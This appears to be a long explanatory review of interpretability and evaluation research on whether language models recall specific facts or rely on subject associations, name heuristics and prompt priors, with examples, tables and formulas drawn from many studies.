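# Do language models recall specific facts or associations around a subject?

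## What it means to store a fact or its surroundings

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Facts help with that prediction, and models learn many of them. Even the early GPT models reliably continue "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". How they do this is less clear. The model may have retrieved a stored fact about where the tower stands. Or "Seattle" may be the place name most strongly associated with the Space Needle in the training text, in which case the model would produce it after almost any prompt about the tower that calls for a city.

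Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Obama, born in, Honolulu). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used this form to study recall. They gave the model a prompt that expressed the subject and the relation, and the model had to supply the object.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompts "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and "Barack Obama studied in the city of". The答案 to the first is Honolulu. The paper counts Chicago as the correct answer to the second, but Obama didn't study there. He went to school in Honolulu and Jakarta, then to Occidental College in Los Angeles, Columbia University in New York and Harvard Law School in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He worked as a community organizer, taught law and entered politics in Chicago.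 The mistake is easy to miss because Obama is closely associated with Chicago, and a model that relied on association would make the same mistake. Chicago would be a correct answer to "Barack Obama taught law in the city of".

### Four routes to an answer

When most people say that a model knows something, they mean fact-specific recall. The answer depends on both the subject and the relation, and comes from a stored link between them and the object. Subject association depends only on the subject. Given "Obama was born in", the model picks an answer strongly linked to Obama, whether or not it fits "born in".

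A heuristic is a guess from a surface cue, often the name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the children's author Astrid Lindgren. A model could correctly give her birthplace as "Sweden" by assuming that a person with a Swedish-sounding name comes from Sweden. A prompt prior is a guess from the wording of the prompt, regardless of the subject. "London" follows "was born in" so often that a model may produce it for anybody, including Adam Doe, a fictitious person in the same paper.

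For Obama, the four routes would lead to roughly these answers, supposing that Chicago is the city a model links to him most strongly:

| Route | "was born in the city of" | "studied in the city of" | "taught law in the city of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-specific recall | Honolulu | Los Angeles, New York or Cambridge | Chicago |
| Subject association | Chicago | Chicago | Chicago |
| Name heuristic | a Kenyan city, such as Nairobi | a Kenyan city | a Kenyan city |
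| Prompt prior | London | a city that often follows "studied in" | a city that often follows "taught law in" |

A single cell of the table can't show whether a model has stored the fact or only the association. A model that completes the law-teaching prompt with "Chicago" could have either. If Honolulu were the city most strongly associated with the subject, association alone would also produce the correct birthplace. Heuristics and prompt priors also give correct answers for plenty of people, since many people with Swedish names come from Sweden and many people were born in London.

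*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT, a Google language model, correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. BERT scores 50 percent on these two questions, but the mistake about Ceccaldi makes the correct answer about Marais no longer look like knowledge. BERT also gave Albanian for the French-speaking actress Orane Demazis.

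The same doubt applies to more technical work. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier studies had treated as cases of recall. They flagged 510 as likely to rest on heuristics, and 365 as concerning facts too obscure for the model to have memorised. They judged obscurity by Wikipedia page views, which only roughly indicate what a model has read, so the 365 is an estimate. Even so, much of the standard evidence on recall may come from prompts that the model completes in other ways.

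### Where the subject and the relation meet

Some of the later evidence comes from inside the model, and following it takes a little machinery. A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea comes out as four tokens: Piet, ro, Men, nea. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. Every layer changes it by addition:

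new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + MLP update

Only attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms each token's hidden state separately. Researchers often describe it as a memory because its first half acts like a key, responding to a pattern in the hidden state, and its second half adds a stored value. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the prompt's final token, here "of", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

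In GPT-style models attention only looks backwards. The token "Obama" can draw on "Barack" but not on "was born in", which comes later. The last subject token is therefore the earliest position where the whole name is available, and much of the information about the subject gathers there. It also follows that the hidden states at "Obama" are identical, at every layer, whether the prompt goes on to ask about birth or about teaching law. Whatever the model assembles at that token, it assembles without regard to the question. The relation can only make a difference further along. (BERT reads in both directions, so this reasoning does not apply to it.)

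Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps. Early MLP layers add attributes of the subject to the representation of its last token, information from the relation's words moves to the final token, and attention then extracts a matching attribute from the subject. Two kinds of intervention support accounts like this. Causal tracing corrupts the subject and then restores single hidden states to see which bring the answer back, and attention knockout blocks attention between chosen tokens.

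### Three things called context

The claim that models learn "context" rather than facts can mean several things, because the literature uses the word for at least three.

A fact's "surroundings" sometimes means the text around it in training. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) contrast two passages about France. One states that the capital is Paris. The other assigns colours to London, Paris and Rome, with green for Paris, and then says that the capital of France is coloured in green. Both convey the fact, but only the plain statement makes Paris the city that appears most often with France. Co-occurrence can mislead models, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models named Toronto as the capital of Canada because it appears so often with the country's name.

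Context can also mean the subject's semantic neighbourhood, which is the set of entities, attributes and topics that the model has learned from text to associate with a subject such as Obama, whatever relation a prompt asks about. Geva and colleagues examined such neighbourhoods by converting the hidden state at the last subject token into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. For Iron Man, GPT-2's top tokens included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included Indonesia and Jakarta, but also Thailand and Bangkok, so a neighbourhood evidently contains more than facts about its subject. Neighbourhoods also differ in domain breadth, meaning how many different attributes, relations and topics they include. Domain breadth is separate from how often the subject appears in text.

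The wording of a prompt can also affect whether a model gives the answer it learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, told 31 models that a country's capital was some other city and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, but changing only the form of the question could shift how often a model did so by up to 95 percentage points, according to the results section (the abstract gives 80). A prompt can also lower recall without contradicting the fact. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared direct questions, such as one about the capital of Germany, with questions that reach the same fact through a person in a described situation ("Which city does Alex go to?"). Recall was consistently lower for the indirect questions, though the drop was smaller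 in larger models. A wrong answer to prompts like these is therefore poor evidence that the model hasn't stored the fact.

The dispute over whether models recall facts or associations is mainly about the semantic neighbourhood. Training text matters because it creates that neighbourhood, and the prompt matters because it can interfere when researchers try to measure the neighbourhood.

### What each explanation predicts

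If a model recalls specific facts about Obama, its answer should change with the relation, from Honolulu for "born in" to Chicago for "taught law in". If it relies only on association, it should give the same city for both. Changing the subject while keeping the relation tests for the other two routes, a name heuristic and a prompt prior. A model using a name heuristic should give the same answer for an invented person with a similar name, about whom it cannot have memorised anything. A model relying on a prompt prior, the answer that the rest of the prompt makes likely, should give nearly the same answer for any subject.

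Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, blanked out the subject of each prompt, so that BERT had to guess a birthplace, for example, without knowing whose it was. They compared the distribution of these guesses with the distribution of its answers when the subject was included. The correlation exceeded 0.6 in more than half of the relations. BERT is small by present standards and we can infer little about current models from this figure, but the test works on any model.

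A model that recalls a specific fact should also give the same answer when the prompt is reworded. But so should a model that relies on associations or name heuristics, since the subject is still in the prompt, so this test mostly removes answers that come from prompt priors or random guesses. Saynova and colleagues use paraphrases to test confidence, counting an answer as confident if it is among the model's top three completions for at least five of them. They require this of heuristic answers as well as recalled ones.

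Recall does not always survive rewording either. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) kept the fact fixed and changed only the subject's name. Pythia-12B, an open research model, gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym Jack Back. In a preliminary test, that model answered correctly under one name and incorrectly under the other for 23.7 percent of such pairs. Across 13 models, differences in spelling had little effect, while aliases and abbreviations disrupted recall more. A model can evidently hold a fact but fail to recall it when the question uses an alias, so recall can survive some rewordings and not others.

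Negation offers another way to test whether a model has learned a fact or only which words occur together. A model that has learned only co-occurrence should give "Paris" about the same probability after "The capital city of France is not" as after "The capital city of France is". Zhang and colleagues divide the answer's probability after the plain wording by its probability after the negated one. A ratio close to 1 suggests co-occurrence, while a model that has learned the fact should have a ratio well above 1.

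The most demanding prediction is about what happens when the model itself is edited. Meng and colleagues rewrite part of one MLP layer to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, for example. If a model stores facts separately, an edit that moves Obama's birthplace to Chicago should hold when the question is reworded, and should not change the model's other answers about him or the birthplaces it gives for other people from Honolulu. If it stores mostly associations, the edit should also change other answers that should have stayed the same, which Meng and colleagues call bleedover and expect mainly in related subjects. But a model that now places Obama's birth in Chicago should also place it in Illinois, so only changes that do not follow from the edit count against separate storage.

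### A bundle of attributes and a way to select from it

A model can use both recall and association, although these predictions treat them as alternatives. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) describe how, using two sets. S contains the subject's attributes under any relation, and R contains the objects that fit the relation for any subject. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", S includes NBA, Lakers and USA, R includes tennis, golf and football, and basketball belongs to both. In the model Pythia-2.8B, they found that some attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) promote members of S and others promote members of R. Basketball becomes the top prediction because the contributions from both kinds of head add up. The heads that read the subject promote its attributes whatever the question is. For example, one still promotes "basketball" after "Michael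 Jordan is from the country of".

More recent work supports the idea that the relation selects from what the model holds about a subject. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) took the hidden state at the final token of a prompt about the language of Japan and used it to replace the corresponding state in a prompt about the capital of France. In the middle layers, the model then typically answered "French", applying the first prompt's relation to the second prompt's country. Across several kinds of relation, 79 to 86 percent of these transplants had this effect at the best layer of each of four models, and at most 11 percent produced the first prompt's answer. The transplanted state carried a specific answer only in later layers.

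For some relations, the selection may be quite simple. *Factual Association* (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024), an overview of this research, describes experiments that approximate a relation with a single linear transformation. One such transformation yields "trumpet" when applied to the hidden state for Miles Davis and "saxophone" when applied to the one for John Coltrane. The approximation is worse for other relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive.

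Obama's birthplace is a harder case than Bryant's sport. Chicago belongs to S, because Obama taught there, and to R, because other people were born there. Honolulu also belongs to both sets. The model would therefore choose the city more strongly associated with Obama, unless it also stores a link between Honolulu and "born in" that is specific to him. Fact-specific recall requires this link in addition to the associations. If the link is missing or too weak and the model answers "Chicago", Cheang and colleagues call the error an associated hallucination, a false answer that depends strongly on what the model has learned about the subject. Prompts about a subject with several attributes of the same type are thus much better for distinguishing fact-specific recall from association than prompts about Bryant's sport.

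Even a single relation can have different objects at different times. The correct completion of "Obama lived in the city of" is Jakarta for 1969, New York for 1982 and Chicago for 1986. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined prompts that name a date, using four open-weight models. The date influenced the answer through the hidden state at the last subject token and directly at the final token. For most prompts, both routes contributed.

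## What answers to altered questions show

Researchers can test recall without looking inside a model by changing a question and comparing the answers. A useful change alters the clues a model could guess from but not the correct answer. For example, a question about which sport a footballer plays could use his nickname instead of his full name. This removes any clue in the full name, but the correct answer is the same.

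### Questions with a clue in the name

The early tests mostly used LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) used LAMA to argue that BERT-large held relational knowledge comparable to that in a database that software had extracted from text. On open-domain questions, BERT-large had the correct answer among its top ten guesses 57.1 percent of the time, against 63.5 percent for such a database.

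The answers to many LAMA questions can be guessed from the subject's name, though. Poerner and colleagues removed these questions in two steps. They first removed questions where the answer is part of the subject's name, such as who produces the Fiat Multipla. This took out 12 percent of all questions and 81 percent of those about manufacturers. Then, for questions about people, they asked BERT which language, city or country each part of the person's name is common in, and removed the question if the correct answer was among BERT's top three. For example, they removed the question about Tommy Nilsson's native language because BERT ranked Swedish first for "Nilsson". This second filter removed more than half of the questions about nationality and native language.

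The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over relations.

| Questions kept | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-base, vector in place of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| No answers inside the subject's name | 22.3 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| No guessable personal names either | 20.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 |

BERT-base lost almost a third of its score. Harder remaining questions don't fully explain the drop, because the score in the last column hardly changed. In that version, Poerner and colleagues replaced the subject's name with a vector derived from Wikipedia's text and links, so the model couldn't use clues in the name.

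The filters rule out most name heuristics, but BERT may not have recalled the remaining 20 percent, since prompt priors and subject associations could still produce correct answers. The filters probably also removed some facts that BERT knew. Saynova and colleagues later used the same kind of name filter, along with one for prompt priors, to build their PrISM datasets.

The best evidence on names for current models comes from Wang and Song's *When the Text Is Silent* (2026). They wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave each person the name of one of 995 public figures. In one text, the only details are that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden. They then put control names into the same texts. Some controls shared the figure's first name or surname, some differed from the full name by one letter, and some were unrelated. Three models had to label the person's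 occupation, age bracket and country using only the text, and could answer that the information wasn't there.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always gave that answer for these three attributes. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's real occupation in 17.0 percent of cases. It did so in about 1 percent of cases for names one letter off, and never for names that shared only a first name or surname. These answers evidently came from what the model had learned about the particular person, not from a name heuristic. But "entertainment" is also the occupation most strongly associated with Crow, so the test can't show whether the answer came from a stored fact or an association.

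It also doesn't show that current models have stopped guessing from names. All three models still frequently inferred gender from a name when the text didn't indicate it, even though the instructions discouraged guessing.

### Answers that follow the wording

Cao and colleagues suspected that BERT's LAMA score came largely from prompt priors. In LAMA, the five most common answers for a relation cover 48 percent of its questions on average, so a model that favours the right few cities will often be correct about birthplaces. The researchers therefore built WIKI-UNI, a dataset with the same 41 relations in which every answer to a given relation appears equally often. In WIKI-UNI, the five most common answers cover less than 8 percent of the questions.

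BERT gave much the same answers on both datasets. Its five most frequent answers made up 58 percent of the total on LAMA and 52 percent on WIKI-UNI, but its accuracy fell from 30.4 to 16.5 percent. Some of the fall may have come from rarer places that appeared little in BERT's training data. Even so, the LAMA score would overstate how many facts BERT had learned, because when it hadn't learned a fact, it seems to have given an answer that suited the wording, and on LAMA such answers were often correct.

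Cao and colleagues also disagreed with an earlier explanation of why some prompts work better than others. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, searched automatically for better prompts and raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1 to 39.6 percent. They attributed the increase to knowledge that poor wording had hidden. Cao and colleagues found that the better prompts were mostly ones for which the model's most frequent answers happened to match LAMA's. For questions about where somebody worked, "used to work in" gave 11 percent accuracy and "was born in" gave 40 percent. A model that was retrieving workplaces should do worse when the prompt asks for a birthplace, so at least part of the improvement can't have come from recall.

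A prompt prior is fairly easy to measure. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) describes replacing the subject with meaningless tokens and calculating how strongly the model still prefers some answers:

bias level = 1 − H / H_max

Here H is the entropy of the model's distribution over the candidate answers, which rises as the probability is spread more evenly, and H_max is its value when all candidates are equally likely. The bias level is 0 if the model has no preference and 1 if it puts all the probability on one answer. Priors can differ a lot between wordings of the same relation. For questions about what kind of thing a subject is, the average probability of "science" was 8 percent over all the prompts, but 53 percent for one prompt about a thing containing the subject "as one of its elements". Averaging over several wordings therefore helps reduce the effect of any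 single prompt's prior.

### Other names and indirect mentions

Asking about the same subject under a different name is a stricter test of name heuristics than removing guessable names. Nishida and colleagues built such a test from Wikipedia's redirects, which take a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Editors label many redirects by type, so the researchers could separate birth names from initialisms and misspellings. They collected 14,672 fact triples in 16 relations and asked about each fact under the article's title and under at least one other name.

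Among aliases and abbreviations, the models had particular trouble with initialisms. They did better with long versions of a name, possibly because these keep some of the words a model has learned to link to the subject. Sometimes an alias worked better than the article's title. Pythia-12B answered "baseball" when asked which sport José García Castro plays, but correctly answered "soccer" when the question used his nickname, Pepillo II.

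Pythia-12B answered 23.7 percent of pairs correctly under only one name. This figure understates how fragile recall can be, because pairs with two wrong answers count as consistent. Of the 7,106 pairs that the model answered correctly under the usual name, it failed on 2,821 (about 40 percent) under the other name.

Still, what a model reads about a subject under one name may improve its answers under another. Nishida and colleagues counted names in the training text of ten models and compared the counts with accuracy. For Pythia-12B and questions with the usual name, accuracy rose with the total number of mentions under all names, even with the frequency of the usual name held constant (a partial correlation of 0.148). With total mentions held constant, the frequency of the usual name made almost no difference (−0.009). These correlations are weak, but they suggest that the model doesn't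 learn a separate set of facts for each name. If it did, only the frequency of the name in the question should matter.

A model that answers a question about Stevie Wonder correctly under both his stage name and his birth name, "Stevland Hardaway Judkins", is probably not relying on a clue in either name. It may still be relying on a prompt prior or an association with Wonder.

*Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* deals better with prompt priors because it replaces the familiar wording altogether. In one prompt, an invented person travels to a country on business and has to fill in government forms, and the model has to name the official language to use. The study covered 1,742 facts, nine models and five languages. Recall fell most for native languages, capitals and company headquarters, and hardly at all for continents, perhaps because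 there are few to choose from. For manufacturers, the indirect question improved recall in English and Chinese.

When the researchers used common Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or English names for the traveller in the English prompts, a model's accuracy typically varied by only about one percentage point. A correct answer is therefore unlikely to come from the traveller's name or from a stock phrase such as "the capital of Germany is". It could still come from a general association with Germany, since the prompt mentions the country.

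Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the scoring method rather than from worse recall. An output counted as correct only if it began with the expected words, so one that opened with a different phrase counted as wrong even if it went on to give the fact.

### Precise answers about invented people

A person who doesn't know where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can still truthfully say "in Australia" or "in his home country". The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers say as much as is useful but only what they have grounds for. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested whether Pythia models likewise give a more general answer when asked about an unfamiliar subject.

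They took facts in eight relations and replaced each real subject with invented ones of a similar kind, such as other Australian-sounding names for Peiper. They counted how often samples of both appeared in Pythia's training text. The median count ranged from 112 to 1,989 for real subjects, depending on the relation, and from zero to two for invented ones. They then let Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-12B complete the prompts freely. The models overwhelmingly gave specific answers, whether or not the subject existed.

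A model's first word might commit it to a specific answer. To check this, Srinivas and colleagues also compared the probabilities of complete answers, such as a wrong city and a true but general phrase like "a region in his country". The smaller models assigned higher probability to the general answers, while the larger ones assigned higher probability to the specific ones. Adding more description of the subject to the prompt strengthened the preference for specific answers.

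An invented cyclist has no birthplace to retrieve, so a specific answer has to come from his name, the wording or the rest of the description. The test therefore shows that precision is not a sign of recall. It is weaker evidence that models' answers don't reflect their uncertainty. People rarely write that somebody "was born in a region in his country", so a model trained on their text will assign the phrase a low probability even if it is true. The Pythia models also weren't trained to follow instructions or admit ignorance. In Wang and Song's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash reliably abstained when given both the instruction and the option to do so.

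### A false answer in the prompt

Researchers can also add a misleading clue instead of removing clues. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) stated a false capital in the prompt and then asked for the country's capital. For example, if the prompt said that the capital of Poland was London, a model that answered "London" had followed the prompt, while one that answered "Warsaw" had used its memory. They paired 248 countries with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts.

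The experiments used GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The models gave the true capital more often when the country was common in the training text, and also when the false city in the prompt was common there. Larger models gave the true capital more often than smaller ones. As model size grew, this increase appeared first for common countries and then for rarer ones.

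Fouilhé and colleagues extended this experiment to 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters and to five more relations. Across all relations, the correlation between a model's size and its use of memory was 0.53. It was about 0.8 for athletes' sports, books' authors and companies' founders, and 0.48 for capitals.

Part of this is that larger models have learned more facts. Without the false statement, the accuracy of the Pythia models rose from 13 percent for the smallest to 53 percent for the largest. Those with up to 2.8 billion parameters didn't name a single book's author correctly, so they had no correct answer to recall instead of the one in the prompt. Questions about capitals and official languages are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters answered at least 85 percent of them correctly without the false statement.

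The relationship with model size is less clear when the false passages are longer. In *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) gave models whole paragraphs that implied something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and had them choose between the true answer and the paragraph's. When not instructed to rely on the paragraph, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose the false answer 1 percent of the time, the 70-billion-parameter model 73 percent, and GPT-4 Turbo 1 percent.

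The effect of subject frequency also varies. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how common each country's name is in ordinary text and found clear support for the earlier result in 17 of the 31 models. The table shows how often five of the models gave the true capital despite the false statement.

| Model | Rarest tenth of countries (%) | Most common tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9 | 74.5 |
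| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0 | 65.9 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 62.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4 | 9.3 |

Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that the larger Qwen3 models may have been trained on so much text that they store facts about even rare countries firmly, or that the study's frequency estimates don't match the models' training data. A simpler possible explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it almost never gave the true capital after this prompt, which left hardly any variation for frequency to explain. The model had learned the capitals, since it gave the true one 95 percent of the time when the question was reworded as a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of".

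Wang and Song found the same thing in a more extreme form. Their three models recognised 93 to 99 percent of the public figures. But when the text contradicted an attribute the models remembered, for instance by describing the person as a plumber in Winnipeg, none of them ever answered with the remembered attribute. The models had been instructed to use only the text.

A model that answers "Warsaw" when the prompt gives another city as Poland's capital is more informative than one that follows the prompt. The answer rules out copying, and it makes a prompt prior unlikely because it has to fit Poland in particular. But Warsaw is probably also the city that models most strongly associate with Poland. The experiments on capitals can't separate recall of the fact from this association, since the false city is always the capital of some other country. A better test would be to tell a model that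 the capital of Canada is Toronto. Association would then favour "Toronto", and only a stored link between Canada, "capital" and Ottawa would favour "Ottawa".

### Absent or hard to reach

A model that fails an altered question may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned the fact but be unable to retrieve it from that question. Jiang and colleagues concluded that any single prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. This isn't strictly true, because lucky guesses can make a model seem to know facts it doesn't.

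Pythia-12B may also fail on an alias because it hasn't learned whose alias it is. For example, it may have learned that David Guetta is a DJ but not that Jack Back is David Guetta. Nishida and colleagues tested this with yes-or-no questions, such as whether NYT is an initialism for *The New York Times*. The model answered yes for 33 percent of the true pairs and no for 71 percent of the false ones, which is barely better than chance on average. Missing links between names could explain many of its failures, but not why initialisms caused more trouble than long names, since the model recognised both about equally well.

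A model can also answer from a heuristic even when it can recall the relevant facts. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers was longer, and separately asked for the length of each. The models often chose the river that was shorter by their own figures, and they would have been correct more often if they had used those figures.

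Three cues influenced the choice: which river came first in the question, which was more popular, and which was more closely associated with words like "longest". Lehmann and colleagues balanced the questions so that each cue pointed to the correct answer half the time. Order had the largest effect. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be correct when the longer river was in the position the model preferred. For the smallest models, these cues predicted the choice better than the models' own figures did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their figures when these were accurate, and all the models used their figures more when asked to reason in writing first. A model that answers using a heuristic may therefore still know the fact.

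If a model answers correctly when a question is reworded, that is some evidence that it had learned the fact but failed to retrieve it under the earlier wording. Pythia-12B answered "baseball" for Pepillo II's full name but "soccer" for his nickname, which suggests that it had learned his sport. But soccer is also a sensible guess for someone with a Spanish nickname. If the model had been wrong under both names, we couldn't have told from its answers alone whether its hidden states still contained the fact, or whether the training text had stated it only in some other form.

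## How the training text teaches facts and co-occurrence

Models learn facts and associations from the same text, where the two usually appear together. Many of the documents that mention both Obama and Honolulu probably also mention that he was born there, so it is hard to tell whether a model has learned the fact or the association from them. Some researchers count how often words appear together, which gives them co-occurrence statistics, and compare these counts with the answers of existing models. Other researchers train models on invented facts so that the researchers know exactly what the text contained.

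### Counts from existing training text

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, asked whether BERT and similar models complete "Barack Obama was born in" with the place that appears most often with Obama, ignoring the word "born". The most direct test would be to change how often Obama and each place appear together in the training text and retrain the model, but the researchers considered this impractical and estimated the effect from existing models.

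They examined three statistics that a model might rely on. It might repeat a sentence it has seen word for word, give the object that appears most often with the prompt's wording (a prompt prior), or give the object that appears most often with the subject (subject association).

To measure subject association, the researchers counted how often each subject and object shared a sentence in BERT's training text, English Wikipedia and a collection of books. They then compared each subject's most frequent object with the runner-up. For the browser Safari, these were Apple (269 sentences) and Google (256). Some prompts required a true fact, such as whose product Safari is. Others required the same type of answer but for a different relation, such as "Safari was sold to". A model that has learned only the association should answer "Apple" to both.

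Frequent pairs may differ from rare ones in other ways, so the researchers adjusted for the number of shared sentences:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Here X is whether the object is the subject's most frequent one, Y is whether the model gives that object as the answer, and Z is the number of shared sentences, grouped into five bands. The term do(X) means setting X by intervention instead of observing it. The formula compares cases within each band, then averages over the bands. The effect is the difference between the results when X is true and when X is false. The table gives this effect in percentage points for all three statistics.

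| Model | Exact sentence | Prompt's wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| BERT-base, mean of 25 training runs | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, trained on BERT's data | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

A model that always answered correctly would score only 0.2 in the last column, and models with random weights scored about zero. BERT therefore seems to rely on the word that appears most often with the subject, though not for most of its answers. RoBERTa learned from the same text but relied more on the prompt's wording, so the text alone doesn't determine which statistic a model uses.

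The averages also combine relations with very different results. In the 25 BERT models, the subject effect was about 58 points for manufacturers and capitals but only 1.9 for birthplaces, the relation in the researchers' own example about Obama. The small effect doesn't show that BERT recalled birthplaces, because it would also be small if the model guessed them from names or from the prompt's wording.

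The figure for manufacturers may be too high. Poerner and colleagues found that most LAMA questions about manufacturers contain the answer in the subject's name. Every sentence that names the Fiat Multipla contains "Fiat", so the co-occurrence count is high, but BERT could have copied the word from the prompt. Elazar and colleagues adjusted only for the variables in their causal model, and they acknowledge that an unobserved variable could bias the estimates.

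Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied larger models, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They counted how many documents in the models' training text contained both the subject and each possible object, then used these counts alone to answer LAMA questions. The candidate answers were all the objects that are correct for some subject under the relation, and they chose the one that shared the most documents with the question's subject. This was correct about 60 percent of the time, the same as GPT-J choosing from the same candidates.

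The result shows that a model could do well on LAMA without storing any link between a particular subject, relation and object. GPT-J's equal score doesn't mean that it uses the counting method, or even that it gives the same answers. The counting method also relies on more than association, because its list of candidates includes only objects that fit the relation. It combines the subject's attributes with those objects, like the attention heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia.

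GPT-J's errors are more direct evidence. It named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, but the correct answer in LAMA is Nokia. Google appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 training documents, and Nokia did in 1,744. This was an actual error, whereas Kang and Choi's example of Toronto as the capital of Canada is hypothetical. In 38 percent of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the correct one did. For facts whose correct answer hardly ever appeared with the subject, the share was 95 percent.

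Part of that rise is expected, because when the correct answer almost never appears with the subject, almost any plausible wrong answer will appear with it more often. Better evidence that GPT-J favors answers that often appear with the subject is that, for these rare facts, its wrong answers appeared in 26 percent of the subject's documents on average, compared with 1 percent for the correct answers. Even this difference could partly be due to a prompt prior. For example, GPT-J gave London as the birthplace of Tim Mitchell, who was born in Detroit, but London is a common answer to questions about birthplaces and also appears in documents about many different people.

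Kang and Choi also found that accuracy fell as the correct pair became rarer, regardless of model size. The pattern held for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though they had to substitute another model's training text for these two. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that the number of passages containing both subject and answer tracks accuracy more closely than the subject's Wikipedia page views do. But a model that learned only from explicit statements would show the same pattern, because when a pair rarely appears together, the training text also contains few statements of the fact.

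The results of an attempt to correct the bias fit this explanation. Kang and Choi trained GPT-J further on LAMA facts after removing the half with the most frequent pairs. The model learned more of the rare facts in that training set but did no better on rare facts outside it. The extra training might have helped with those outside facts if the model had already learned them from the original text and merely favored more frequent words, but it could not have helped if the model had never learned them.

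Retraining on altered text has since become more practical. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes how to edit the documents used to train the open OLMo 2 models, to change how often terms appear together, and then repeat part of the training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that part can be as short as 150 steps.

### Invented capitals, stated or implied

Zhang and colleagues invented 20 countries so that they would know what the models had seen about each one. Each country has a capital that is famous for an animal. For example, Andoria's capital, Copperton, is famous for its lion. They fine-tuned existing models on these facts, which means they trained the models further on a small amount of new text.

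One version of the text stated each fact in about ten different wordings. The other only implied it, through colours, as in the earlier passage about France and Paris, or through multiple-choice questions whose answer was a letter. Three randomly chosen cities appeared alongside the correct one each time. This weakened the co-occurrence but didn't entirely remove it, because Copperton appeared in every passage about Andoria's capital, while each other city usually appeared in only some of them.

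They tested what the models had learned with a comparison ratio and the negation ratio described earlier:

comparison ratio = p(correct city | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(another city | "The capital city of Andoria is")

negation ratio = p(correct city | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(correct city | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

The following probabilities are made up to show the difference.

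| What the model has learned | Copperton after "is" | Another city after "is" | Copperton after "is not" | Comparison ratio | Negation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only co-occurrence | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.60 | 300 | 1 |
| The fact | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 30 | 30 |

Both models prefer Copperton to the other city, but only the second takes account of the "not".

After training on plain statements, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model had a very high log comparison ratio (13.6), but its log negation ratio was 0.003, so the negation ratio was almost exactly 1. After training on the implied facts, the log comparison ratio was 2.1 and the log negation ratio was 3.4. If these are natural logarithms, the model was about 30 times more likely to name the correct city after "is" than after "is not". The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 and Gemma 7B showed the same pattern.

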